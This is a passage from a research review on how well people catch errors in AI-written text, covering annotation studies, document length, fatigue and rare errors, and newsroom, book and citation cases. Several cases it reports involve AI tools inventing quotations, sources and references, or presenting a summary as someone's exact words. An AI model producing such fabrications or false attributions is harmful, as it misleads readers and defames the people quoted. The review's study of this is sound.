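As precautions, the researchers ran three pilot studies, admitted only people with an approval rate above 90% on earlier work, and encouraged them to use the computer's search function. Each worker also received two highlights with obvious errors as attention checks. One described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Workers who passed the checks earned a bonus of £4.60 an hour on top of £8.

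Only 24% of the workers passed. Company experts then examined 60 phrases that workers had flagged, 20 for each type of error, and judged how much each would matter to a customer.

| Experts' judgment | Flagged phrases |
|---|---|
| No error | 32 |
| Error that customers would probably not complain about | 13 |
| Error that customers might complain about | 13 |
| Error that could lead to a compensation claim or serious harm to the company's reputation | 2 |

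Precision in this sample was therefore 28 out of 60, or 47%. Precision across all the flags could differ somewhat, because the experts examined equal numbers of each type and the types were not equally common.

The workers were poor at telling errors from correct phrases. As a group they flagged many correct phrases, but most of them missed an obvious error, a river placed on the wrong continent. Overcaution alone doesn't explain this, because people who flag anything doubtful should have caught that error.

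The two people who checked each highlight also rarely marked the same words. Their overlap, measured by F1, was 0.28 for shorter hotel descriptions and 0.34 for longer ones. It fell to 0.11 and 0.20 when the type of error also had to match.

False alarms were more common with the longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who could not quickly find a detail marked it as an error. This would also explain why overlap was slightly higher for those descriptions, since two workers who give up looking for the same detail will flag the same correct phrase. The difference in overlap is small, though, and the researchers did not test this explanation.

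The workers marked 42% of the highlights as faulty. The failed attention checks suggest that they also missed real errors, so halving that figure would not give the true error rate.

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks with long sources and potentially subjective judgments. Their study doesn't show that careful checkers generally raise so many false alarms. The first annotators in Cecil and Freedman's audit and the radiologists who checked reports for *RadMatch* raised few. Both groups missed errors, but most of their flags were correct.

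### Whether to resolve disagreement or keep it

Some researchers treat disagreement as noise. They assume that each passage has one correct label, which voting, discussion or better training should recover. Thorne and colleagues, for example, settled on one verdict per case using a program that estimates how reliable each annotator is, and dropped the 5% of cases in which the verdict was least certain.

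Other researchers treat disagreement as information. Schmidtová and colleagues used an earlier set of 120 highlights, each judged by 30 people. They excluded anyone who had missed an obvious error, then recorded the percentage of the rest who saw a problem in each highlight, rather than taking a vote.

Treating disagreement as noise makes sense for the koi summary, because anyone who accepts it has made a mistake. It doesn't make sense for the late train, where a vote would only show which threshold more annotators preferred. Both kinds of case can be common in the same dataset. Reviewers for *Verifying the Verifiers* examined doubtful labels in a collection of 1,749 items and found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous items (9.1%). Correcting the wrong labels improves the dataset, but forcing a single label on each ambiguous item hides real uncertainty.

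That uncertainty can greatly change a published error rate. In FaithBench, 39% of GPT-4o's summaries contained an unwanted error. Including summaries whose worst fault was "questionable", meaning that people might reasonably disagree about it, raises the figure to 52%, and also including those whose only departures from the source were benign raises it to 66%. All these rates are high because the researchers selected difficult cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models by unwanted errors alone but tied for seventh when all three kinds were counted.

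Keeping the percentages also has a weakness, because they don't separate errors that most readers miss from matters of judgment. If one reader in five notices a subtle error and one in five objects to a borderline phrase, both passages score 20%, even though the borderline phrase may not need correcting.

Disagreement between language models doesn't show whether people disagree because a text is ambiguous or because some of them missed an error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people on various labelling tasks. In the studies where people agreed less, the models' agreement with a third person was about 0.81 on texts that two other people had labelled alike and 0.65 on texts that those two had labelled differently. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions, but a subtle error that only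 some people and some models notice could produce the same pattern.

Asking annotators for their reasons is a better way to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* found that individual workers could recognize ambiguity, so researchers need not infer it from a split vote. FaithBench's annotators wrote a note about each phrase they marked and could link it to the relevant part of the source. If a disagreement disappears once both annotators have seen the same line, one of them had probably overlooked or misread it. If it persists, the researchers can keep both labels. However, a confident annotator can talk a colleague out of a correct objection.

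Acting on every objection is also unreliable. In SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, a summary counts as consistent with its article only if all three experts gave it the top score. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two language models check the summaries. Two people then reviewed 100 of the cases where the models and the label did not all agree. In 29 of these, at least one expert had objected but neither model flagged an error, and the reviewers rejected the objection in 21.

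### Agreement when everyone misses the same error

Suppose 30 of 100 summaries contain a glaring error, another 20 contain a subtle one, and two annotators catch all the glaring errors and none of the subtle ones. They agree on every summary, so kappa is 1, but they missed 40% of the faulty summaries. This can easily happen because plausible errors tend to fool many people in the same way, as the Moses illusion does.

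Both annotators seem to have missed the errors in many RAGTruth texts. Yu and colleagues relabelled the 2,675 test texts and found errors in 676 (25%) that originally had none marked. The original pairs of annotators disagreed about only 8.2% of whole texts. Even if every disagreement ended with a faulty text being passed as clean, both annotators must have passed the other faulty texts, about 17% of the test set. This assumes that the pairs agreed as often on the test set as on the full collection, and that the new labels are right and not just stricter.

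The SummEval review also suggests that experts can agree and still miss errors. Of the 100 cases reviewed, 61 were summaries that all three experts had given the top score but at least one model had flagged. The reviewers upheld 56 of these flags, including all 34 that both models had raised. If the 142 cases they did not review were similar, about a tenth of the summaries the experts unanimously approved contained an error.

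That estimate may be too high, because the reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding. Also, when the two reviewers could not agree, a vote among the reviewers, both models and the original label decided the final label, so a flag from both models needed the support of only one reviewer. Atasoy and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but the reviewers' initial labels matched in 83 of the 100 cases, so the vote could have decided at most 17.

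A reviewer who sees only disputed passages will therefore not catch errors that every annotator missed, so Cecil and Freedman also used an LLM judge to find passages for their adjudicators.

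## Whether longer documents hide more errors

Most of the texts these annotators checked were short, whereas a deep research report can contain hundreds of claims. People often say that readers miss more errors in longer documents. This could mean that readers miss more errors in total, are more likely to miss at least one, or are more likely to miss any given error.

Suppose 5% of the claims in a text are wrong and a checker catches 60% of the wrong ones, however long the text is.

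| Claims in the text | Errors | Errors missed, on average | Chance of missing at least one | Miss rate per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 92% | 40% |
| 200 | 10 | 4 | 99.4% | 40% |

A checker with 60% recall has a 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%, chance of catching all ten errors in the longest text. An even chance would require a recall of about 93%. As texts get longer, the checker misses more errors and is more likely to miss at least one, even though recall stays the same.

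In the table, each text has exactly the average number of errors for its length. If each claim instead had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that a given claim is wrong and the checker misses it would be 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. The chance of missing no errors would be 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 67%, for the shortest text and 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or 1.8%, for the longest.

Checkers also differ in skill. If half of them caught 90% of errors and the other half caught 30%, they would still miss four of ten errors on average, but about 17% would catch all ten, nearly all of them from the more skilled half.

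### Longer answers contain more errors

The example assumes that the share of wrong claims is the same in long and short texts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They asked it for texts of 100 to 500 words about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. An automatic checker split each text into individual claims and looked for support for each one on Wikipedia, then on Google.

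In the biographies, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The share of unsupported claims in the biographies therefore rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, a 500-word biography had almost nine times as many unsupported claims for a reader to find as a 100-word one.

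Part of this rise may come from the automatic checker, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 claims. Longer biographies probably include more obscure details, and the checker may fail to find evidence for some that are true.

Zhao and colleagues also investigated why accuracy falls. Early mistakes had little effect on the accuracy of later claims. When they put false details in the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, 91.2% of the later claims had support, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. The amount of preceding text also had little effect. A 200-word section about a person's career scored about 92.5% whether it followed 100 or 400 words about their early life.

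Accuracy depended more on how much the model had to write about one topic. Its claims were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate when it wrote 200 words on each of two topics than when it wrote 400 words on one. The researchers conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less certain ones. For example, it wrote in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that he served as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010, but in the 200-word version it wrongly dated his appointment to 2009. An agent that searches the web can look up more facts, so its accuracy may not decline in the same way.

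Other research also finds lower accuracy in longer answers, but not always for the same reason. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), almost all the models answered questions more accurately when asked them one at a time than when several were combined in a single request. Within the combined answers, one mistake tended to be followed by another. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing how correct the earlier text was affected the accuracy of what came next. Zhao and colleagues may have found no such effect because they altered only one sentence, and a wrong date of birth is unlikely to lead a model to misstate someone's career.

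*Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that the number of consistency errors in AI-written stories grew roughly in proportion to story length, though some models followed this pattern much more closely than others.

Whether concise or verbose answers based on retrieved documents score as more faithful can depend on whether researchers adjust for length. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), an LLM judge gave concise answers higher faithfulness scores than verbose ones. After a statistical adjustment for length, the verbose answers scored higher (0.82 versus 0.71). The adjustment may help compare systems, but a person checking a verbose answer still has to examine all of its claims.

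### Direct tests of the miss rate

To test whether readers are also more likely to miss any given error in a longer text, an experiment has to vary the length while keeping the errors and the type of reader the same. Very few experiments do this, and the two clearest ones have conflicting results.

In the experiment by Glenberg and colleagues, students missed 21% of the contradictions in one-paragraph texts and 49% of the same contradictions in three-paragraph texts.

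Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, found almost no difference between checking segments of a translation alone and checking them within a document. Ten professional translators marked errors in Korean translations, most of them done by machine, of English news, social media and fiction. Each segment was a sentence or paragraph, and the documents averaged about 13 segments.

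| Measure | Segment alone | Segment in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 |
| Major errors marked per segment | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Segments with no errors marked | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Time per segment | 76 seconds | 61 seconds |

When the same translator judged a segment both with and without the whole document, the number of errors marked probably did not fall by more than about 3% with the whole document. But the translators marked 13% fewer major errors when they saw whole documents. They may have overlooked some, or the context may have made some errors look less serious.

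This experiment has no list of true errors, so it can't give a miss rate. Seeing the whole document could have revealed some errors, hidden others and shown that some apparent errors weren't errors, leaving the total about the same. The translators also agreed poorly on scores, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.25 in every condition.

The two results may differ because the tasks were different. The translators had to score every segment, so they could not skip any in a longer document. Glenberg's students had to decide for themselves which sentences to compare, and extra paragraphs gave them more possibilities. If this explanation is right, checking a text claim by claim should reduce the effect of length, at least for errors that a checker can find within a single claim. However, neither experiment used texts nearly as long as a research report.

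Agreement between annotators doesn't settle the question either. *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (2020) reports that annotators agreed less about longer translated segments, possibly because these were more mentally demanding. But when workers checked hotel summaries for Schmidtová and colleagues, their annotations overlapped slightly more when the hotel descriptions were longer.

A moderate rise in the miss rate would add fewer missed errors than the extra length itself. In the example above, going from 20 to 200 claims increases the average number of missed errors from 0.4 to 4. If the checker also caught only 50% of errors instead of 60%, the average would rise to 5.

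### Time and fatigue

People could miss a larger share of the errors in a longer document because they have less time to check each claim. In one hour, a checker can spend three minutes on each claim in a text with 20 claims, but only 18 seconds on each in a text with 200.

Carefully checking a long document can take many hours. In *FABLES*, by Kim, Chang and colleagues, readers needed about five and a half minutes to check each claim in a book summary. In a study of research reports by Huang and colleagues, experts spent just over 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds in which people reviewed verdicts from AI agents. A report with 200 claims would take about 18 hours to check at the first rate and 85 hours at the second.

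Judging a whole answer at once is much faster than checking each claim separately. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), faculty members and graduate students took about 6 minutes per answer, roughly as long as the *FABLES* readers took per claim.

Some evidence suggests that hurrying increases misses. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, people who inspect software alone find 40–60% of the errors, and fewer when the inspection is rushed or goes on too long. People also caught more of the distorted questions in the Moses illusion experiment when they had no time limit. But when Kim and Zouhar's translators saw whole documents, they spent 20% less time per segment and still marked almost as many errors. They may have saved time by not having to work out the context afresh for each segment, rather than by checking less carefully.

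Fatigue could make checkers miss more errors even without a deadline. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. According to Vivian Voss's personal blog, detection fell by 10–15% within the first half hour. Watching a clock is more monotonous than checking a report, and a checker can usually take a break.

The evidence from checking AI reports is less precise. Huang and colleagues saw a decline in their pilot annotators but give no figures for it. In response, they built software that let the specialists save their progress and return later. A better test would put the same planted error near the beginning for some checkers and near the end for others. If fatigue lowers recall, checkers who always start at the beginning will be least alert in the later parts of a text, where models also tend to make more mistakes.

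### Distance between conflicting statements

Readers can catch some errors only by connecting two distant passages. Richter and Singer (2017) mention a story in which Mary, described earlier as a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. Each statement is plausible alone, so a reader who has forgotten the first has no reason to question the second.

In a longer document, contradictory statements can be farther apart, and many more pairs of statements could conflict. A text with 20 claims has 190 possible pairs, while one with 200 claims has 19,900. That is too many for a person to compare, so checkers have to rely on memory or search for names and figures that appear more than once.

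There is only weak direct evidence about how the distance between conflicting passages affects detection. Glenberg's contradictory sentences were always next to each other, so distance can't explain why students missed more of them in longer texts. The same team's pilots with a 1,600-word text can't isolate the effect of distance, because no one read a version with the two conflicting passages closer together.

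The translation experiment suggests another reason people leave inconsistencies between passages unmarked. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues made some documents inconsistent by combining segments from different translation systems. When they showed people matching passages and asked which one read like the work of a single translator, people chose the consistent passage 87% of the time. But translators who checked for errors segment by segment marked about as many in the mixed documents as in the consistent ones (2.37 and 2.31 per segment), and the errors they marked did not cluster near the joins between systems.

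The inconsistencies were therefore noticeable, but the translators had nowhere to record a problem with the document as a whole. The same could happen when someone checks a report claim by claim. If a report gives the number of people who improved as 38 of 60 on page 2 and "fewer than half" on page 9, a checker who compares each claim with the trial report should catch the error. If no source is available, the checker may need to check for consistency separately.

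### Rare errors

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports very poor detection of extremely rare items across millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. One explanation is that after many searches without a target, people give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

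Some experiments with text show a similar pattern. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes a test in which 30 students looked for malicious emails and did worst when these made up 1% of the messages, rather than 5% or 20%. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, people judged headlines in feeds that were mostly true or mostly false. They made more mistakes, and made them faster, on whichever type was rarer. Readers of a mostly true feed therefore accepted more of the false headlines, and their task was much like checking a mostly accurate report.

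Adding more people doesn't always solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people labelled medical images. In one, where 10% of the images were positive, individuals missed more than half of the positive cases, and combining more people's judgments did not lower the miss rate.

But a long document can have the same share of wrong claims as a short one, or even a higher share, as GPT-4o's longer biographies did. Errors become rarer only when the additional text is more accurate than the rest, as in Glenberg's experiment, where the two extra paragraphs contained no contradictions. The effect of rare errors on people's vigilance is therefore a bigger concern for very accurate texts than for long ones.

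Making errors rarer can leave fewer of them undetected, even when people miss a larger share. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets if half the images contained one, and 3 of 10 if 1% did.

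## Newsroom and book-publishing cases

Journalists and book editors check text for a living and risk public embarrassment when they miss an error. The evidence on errors they publish anyway comes from case reports rather than experiments. Nobody chose the errors in advance, and outsiders must infer who checked the text, and how, from editors' notes, apologies and other outlets' reporting.

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of such cases for Press Gazette, a British trade publication. By mid-October 2026, it had 33 entries. The largest group involves invented or impersonated authors and experts, which are failures to check identity rather than facts. Other entries concern undisclosed use of AI, altered images, or chatbot remarks left in the text by mistake. About eight mainly concern false statements or invented quotations that real writers published, including the first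 four cases below, while the fifth case is a book.

| Case | What was wrong | Review before publication | Who found it | Time until the publisher or author acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, 2022–23 | Errors in AI-drafted finance articles | Editors worked on every article | Another news site, then CNET's own audit | Up to about three months |
| *Chicago Sun-Times*, 2025 | Invented books in a reading list | None at the newspaper | Readers | 2 days |
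| Ars Technica, 2026 | Invented quotations from a blog post | A co-author trusted the quotations | The man misquoted, and readers | 2 days (removed the same day) |
| *New York Times*, 2026 | AI summary printed as a politician's words | The reporter did not check the AI tool's output | Unclear | 17 days |
| *The Future of Truth*, 2026 | 26 faulty quotations | Five rounds of editing | A newspaper reporter | 6 days |

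### Missing reviews and failed reviews

The *Sun-Times* case is weak evidence about how well people detect errors, because nobody at the newspaper had looked for any. The reading list was part of a 64-page summer guide that the paper bought from King Features, a content distributor owned by Hearst. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes, a vice president at the paper's owner said no one there had reviewed the guide and that they had not historically reviewed King Features inserts.

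Fox News reported that ten of the 15 books on the list in the *Sun-Times* guide did not exist. One was *Nightshade Market*, supposedly by Min Jin Lee. A search for the title would have exposed the error. *The Atlantic* later found invented quotations and experts elsewhere in the guide, according to eWeek. King Features dropped the freelancer who had used AI to write the guide. The *Sun-Times* removed it from its digital edition and now requires content bought from outside to meet its own editorial standards.

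The Danish newspaper *Politiken* required a person to check and approve AI-written fact boxes. In May 2025, it published one that misstated an author's prizes and books. The editor-in-chief acknowledged that nobody had fact-checked the box.

Editors at CNET, a technology news site, outlined short explainers on personal finance, had an AI tool draft them, then expanded and edited the drafts. The editor-in-chief said that an editor with expertise in the topic reviewed and fact-checked each one. Even so, one article stated that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would "earn" $10,300 in the first year, according to B&T, an Australian trade magazine. The account would hold $10,300, but only $300 of that would be interest. An editor could have caught this mistake without checking a source.

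CBS News reported that Futurism had revealed CNET's use of AI to write articles and then found errors in one of them. CNET audited all 77 articles, corrected 41 (53%) and paused the tool. Its editor-in-chief said only a "small number" of the corrections were substantial. Others dealt with incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording, so fewer than 41 articles may have contained a false statement.

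CNET's audit is unusual among newsroom cases because it covered every article, including those nobody had complained about. It can't be used to calculate the editors' miss rate, because CNET did not report how many errors they had removed before publication. But the audit suggests that people find more errors when they return to a text specifically to look for them, as the reviewers did in Cecil and Freedman's audit of medical answers.

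Errors can also get through in very short texts. The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the site's safeguards, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

### When a paraphrase becomes a quotation

All four false-statement cases from 2026 on Tobitt's list involve invented quotations. The Ars Technica case shows how a writer can publish one without meaning to.

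The site's article, published on 13 February, attributed quotes to a blog post by Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. Shambaugh responded in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had never written them. His blog blocks AI programs, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotes.

The reporter, Benj Edwards, gave a different explanation in a statement that appears in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He said he was ill with COVID and had tried to extract quotations from the post with an AI tool. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, put it in his notes as Shambaugh's words, and did not check it against the original. On this account, ChatGPT had the whole post, so the error was not caused by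 lack of access to the source. The post was only a couple of pages long, and searching it for any of the quoted sentences would have exposed the problem.

Ars Technica removed the article the same day. Two days later, the editor-in-chief apologized and reported that a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site later dismissed Edwards and banned reporters from using AI tools to extract or summarize material that they then attribute to a named source.

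The *New York Times* made a similar mistake in a story about Canadian members of parliament who switch parties. In the published quotation, Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, called them "turncoats" and demanded that they resign that night and run in a by-election. In the speech that the *Times* later quoted instead, he did not use that word and proposed that constituents should be able to petition to remove such members, so the error changed the substance as well as the wording. The story, by the paper's Canada bureau chief, appeared on 14 April and also ran in print, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. Editors explained in a note on 1 May that an AI tool had presented its summary of his views as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked it.

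Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor who had run the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, wrote blog posts using AI-generated summaries of reports. A journalist at the Dutch newspaper *NRC* found that 15 of the 53 posts contained quotations he could not verify. Vandermeersch admitted that he had noticed invented quotations in two articles in late 2025 and had not corrected them, so some published errors had been detected but left in place. At the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, someone asked an AI tool to summarize expert quotations from an earlier article without supplying the article. The tool invented experts and quotations, and the paper later removed seven paragraphs.

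In most of these cases, the writer treated an intermediate text, such as a summary or a set of notes, as the source. A colleague who compared the article with that text would have found that they matched, and could have found the error only by checking the original document or recording.

### *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects what people believe, came out in May 2026 from an imprint of BenBella Books. Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude to organize his research, summarize documents and refine the language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes 15 months of editing, with five rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged some of the book's 400-odd citations.

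Five days after publication, a *New York Times* reporter asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation that the book attributed to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The next day, he acknowledged "a handful" of faulty quotations. The *Times* reported finding more than half a dozen in the sections it examined, in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Rosenbaum now puts the total at 26.

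Some of the quotations were pure invention, while others were partly or wholly genuine:

| Person quoted | In the book | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A remark comparing AI language models to a mirror | She never said it. |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations from her book *How Emotions Are Made* | They are not in her book, and she considers them wrong. |
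| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | A quotation from her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | She said it in a radio interview, not in the book. |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | A quotation in two parts | The first part is accurate, but he did not recall using the wording of the second. |

Rosenbaum says the process caught some AI errors. By his account, dead links, false identification numbers for papers, and quotations with no source were easy to spot, while the errors that survived "read cleanly". This is plausible, but he has an obvious interest in showing that the remaining errors were hard to find. BenBella did not respond to the *Times*, so there is no account from the editors of what they checked.

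He also believes that AI tools altered some genuine quotations during editing. If so, a quotation could have been accurate when an editor checked it but wrong in print. To catch such errors, someone would have had to check the quotations again after the last use of AI.

### Why editing can miss an invented quotation

A nonfiction book usually goes through several kinds of editing. One editor considers the argument and structure, and another may work on the sentences. A copyeditor corrects grammar and makes names, dates and spellings consistent, and a proofreader looks for typing and layout mistakes. Fact-checking, which means comparing each statement with its source, is a separate job that publishers often leave to the author.

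The 4,000 tracked changes show little about how much anyone verified. Tracked changes record every edit, even a moved comma, but not checks that found nothing to correct, such as confirming that a quotation matches its source.

Editors will rewrite an author's clumsy sentence, but they generally leave quotations alone because those words belong to someone else. If a quotation is fluent, supports the argument and has a properly formatted citation, editors have little reason to question it during ordinary editing. A copyeditor could have confirmed that Barrett is a real psychologist and that *How Emotions Are Made* is a real book about emotion without finding the error. Barrett noticed at once that the quotations misused scientific terms, but a general editor probably would not have.

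The reliable way to check quotations is to list them all, open each source and search for the exact words. This is easier than checking most unsupported claims, because a genuine quotation should match its source word for word. When a search fails, the checker still has to find out why. Broussard's words, for example, were authentic but weren't in the book Rosenbaum cited. The checker may have to ask the author for a page number or recording, or contact the person quoted. Swisher settled the question about her quotation in a text message.

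### Who finds the errors

In at least five of the eight false-statement cases on Tobitt's list, someone outside the publication found the problem. Several of these people already knew the relevant facts. Shambaugh knew what he had written, and the Dutch novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss noticed that an article in the Dutch edition of *Harper's Bazaar* misdescribed the plot of his own book. The publisher later admitted that the article was AI-written. The emergency physicians who removed an invented splint from a discharge note had a similar advantage, because they had just worked through the patient's record.

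Some published mistakes required no special knowledge to spot. In July 2026, staff at Bristol Live, a British local news site, published a Facebook post that ended with a chatbot's offer to write alternative headlines. The *Telegraph* and *Marie Claire Australia* published articles with similar leftover chatbot text. An attentive reader should have noticed these passages, so most likely nobody read the final text carefully.

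Editors sometimes catch inventions before publication. In June 2025, *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, was preparing an issue about food. One piece, about two local restaurants, included quotations and descriptions of the interiors. The editors became suspicious when they learned that its writer lived outside Canada, and the writer admitted that the people and places were "fictional composites". The editors then questioned the other contributors about their sources, and some supplied fake phone numbers for people they had supposedly interviewed. The magazine delayed the issue. The editors were first alerted by the writer's location rather than by the prose, though they later learned to recognize signs in the writing too.

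Journalists also find many errors when their job is to look for them. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, including serious problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. In a smaller BBC test published in February 2025, 13% of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles differed from the article or did not appear in it.

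These figures describe the assistants of the time. They are not detection rates, because nobody had an independent list of the errors in the answers. The BBC's journalists could also compare the answers with their own organization's reporting, while an editor reading a freelancer's draft may have no such source at hand.

### How much one person can check

AI tools can let a newsroom publish more text without adding anyone to check it. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, Waugh (2026) describes how a single reporter published at least 52 articles on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026, apparently with heavy use of AI. Waugh puts the reporter's output at about 20,000 words a day, mostly rewrites of material from other sources.

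High output limits how thoroughly one person could have checked the articles, though it doesn't prove that they contain errors. Over an eight-hour day, 52 articles leave about nine minutes to write and check each one. If an article of about 385 words made 20 factual claims, and the reporter spent all nine minutes checking them, each claim would get less than 30 seconds. The readers who checked book summaries for *FABLES* took about five and a half minutes per claim.

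Thorough checking can use up the hours that AI saves, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who neglected to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If the same is true of newsrooms, requiring human review will achieve little unless someone checks that the review happens.

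### Errors that never enter the record

A published error appears on a list like Tobitt's only if someone notices it, reports it and attracts enough attention. Publishers can also fix errors quietly. Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistake that reviewers missed in an AI-assisted article from the newspaper chain McClatchy. When someone noticed it, the company removed the line but published no correction, apparently against its own policy. A McClatchy executive said that journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The episode would probably not have become public without the magazine's report.

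No one counts the errors that editors catch. Suppose the drafts at one newsroom contain 1,000 errors and the editors remove 950, while those at another contain 60 and the editors remove 10. Both newsrooms publish 50 errors. If readers notice ten at each, the two have the same public record, although editors caught 95% of the errors at the first and 17% at the second.

The cases that become known are also unlikely to be typical. A book about truth with invented quotations makes a better story than a wrong figure in a local business report. Reporters are also more likely to scrutinize a widely publicized book, and invented quotations may come to light more often than other errors because each one names a person who can deny having said it. A misleading generalization usually has no such witness. (Invented academic and legal citations can also come to light easily, because a reader can look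 up the cited work.)

Even in Rosenbaum's book, whether a passage counted as an error could depend on whether it was in quotation marks. McIntyre told the *Times* that the ideas attributed to him were consistent with his work, and that the wording he didn't recognize would probably have been acceptable as a paraphrase.

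## Fabricated references in papers, reports and court filings

Researchers can count fabricated references more systematically than newsroom errors, because anyone can look up a cited work, usually without knowing the subject. They can search thousands of published papers for invented references that authors, reviewers and editors all let through. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider science the best field for such a search, because it has large publication indexes and several layers of review.

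This test covers only the easiest part of checking a reference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues believe that real works cited for claims they do not support are more common than invented ones, and harder to detect.

### Counts in published papers

| Papers searched | Number searched | Papers with an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 (AI) | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |
| Three language-processing conferences, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.3% |
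| The same three conferences, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.6% |
| Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–25 | 56,381 | 486 | 0.9% |
| Medical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | About 2.5 million | 2,810 | 0.1% |
| Computing education, 2021 to April 2026 | 5,225 | 14 | 0.3% |

These shares are only loosely comparable, because each team defined and searched for invented references differently.

The NeurIPS count comes from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. Three to five experts review each paper submitted to the conference. GPTZero's software flagged references that it could not find on the web or in academic databases, and its staff then checked the flags and identified 100 invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) later sorted these by type.

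GPTZero has a commercial interest in a high count, but an academic team's figure for the same conference is no lower. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found invalid citations in 1.5% of NeurIPS papers from 2020 to 2025. This figure covers more years than GPTZero's and also includes badly garbled references to real works.

Xu and colleagues also found that invalid citations predate chatbots. Across the eight conferences they studied, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid citation in each year from 2020 to 2024, and 1.61% did in 2025. The earlier rate would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025.

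Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, extracted about 740,000 citations from papers at language-processing conferences. They concentrated on those that seemed to refer to the field's own archive or to arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Software found 2,950 papers with at least one citation whose title matched nothing in the databases. The researchers then searched for these citations by hand, stopping at the first confirmed invented reference in each paper. They found 295 papers with invented references, which is a minimum because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt. More than half were from one conference, EMNLP 2025, where 3.7% of papers were affected.

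*Fabricated citations*, a research letter by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* in May 2026, measured how many biomedical papers contain an invented reference. The share rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The team's software was correct for 91% of the references it classed as fabricated, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 it flagged may have been real.

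One in 277 is probably too low. Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched much the same collection of medical papers with a different method. They measured how many references had no database match before ChatGPT appeared and treated any later increase as invented references. They estimated that medical papers gained about 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in over three years.

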